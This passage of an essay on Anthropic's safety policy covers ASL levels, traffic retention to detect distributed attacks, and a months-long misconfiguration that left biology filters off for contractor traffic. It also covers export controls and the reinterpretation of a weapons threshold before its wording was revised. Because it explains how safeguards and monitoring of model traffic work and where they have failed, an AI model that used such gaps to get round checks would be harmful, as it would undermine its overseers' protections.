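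Anthropic later brought back some measures from the old policy individually. The 2023 text required it to keep the inputs and outputs of ASL-3 models for at least 30 days. In June 2026, it began retaining all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread across many requests.

Even a well-chosen safeguard can fail in practice. From May 2025 until April 2026, a faulty setting kept the biology filters that Anthropic had introduced with ASL-3 from running on traffic from the contractors who rated its models' answers. About 50,000 contractors, vetted only by the companies that supplied them, exchanged some 133 million messages and replies with the models. The setting also stopped the system from recording which exchanges the filters would have flagged. A later review found no evidence of worrying misuse.

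The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes this as the most serious disclosure in the August report. Anthropic had correctly applied its named weapons threshold but failed to run the safeguard everywhere. The same mistake could have happened under a level defined in general terms.

### A signal to the public

A numbered level is easy to remember and compare, but people can learn little from it about the danger. When Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 in 2025, people could not tell from the label alone that the concern was weapons and not automated research. Anthropic used no new level for Mythos Preview, but still explained the danger clearly by describing specific flaws the model had found. It was also discussing the model's cyber capabilities with US officials.

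Governments can also restrict models without using ASLs. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their launch. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

A level such as ASL-4 would be more useful for a danger that is hard to demonstrate. When Anthropic met the automated-research threshold in November, few people outside the field would have understood what that meant. "Claude has reached ASL-4" would have been easier to notice, but it would have started an argument, because these models meet some of the 2023 criteria much more clearly than others.

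### Honouring thresholds as written

The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons was open to interpretation, although a named threshold should be harder to reinterpret than a general level. In April 2026, Anthropic conceded that on "a very literal reading" of the wording then in force, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave the "significant help" it described, because they made the relevant people more productive in general. Anthropic said this reading did not match the danger it had in mind, and judged that the model had not crossed the threshold. It planned to revise the wording, and did so seven weeks later.

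Mowshowitz writes that he takes such thresholds seriously but no longer literally. If a model crosses one in a way that seems harmless, he expects the company to change the threshold or find another way around it. If a model is obviously dangerous without crossing a threshold, he expects the company to act as if it had. The weapons threshold fits his first prediction, and Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview fits the second.

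He would prefer companies to honour a threshold even when they think a case should not count, because a company rushing to release a model will find reasons to make an exception. He accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, since otherwise they could never write strict ones. But he thinks they should need much stronger reasons to do so, especially when a pending release prompts the change.

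Anthropic had a good reason to revise the weapons threshold, because a test that many ordinary models pass can't identify the dangerous ones. But it relied on the new meaning before changing the text. It could have treated Mythos Preview as over the threshold until the board approved new wording. That would have been a small burden, since at that threshold the policy required only broader filters and advice to policymakers, and Anthropic was not releasing the model to the public anyway.
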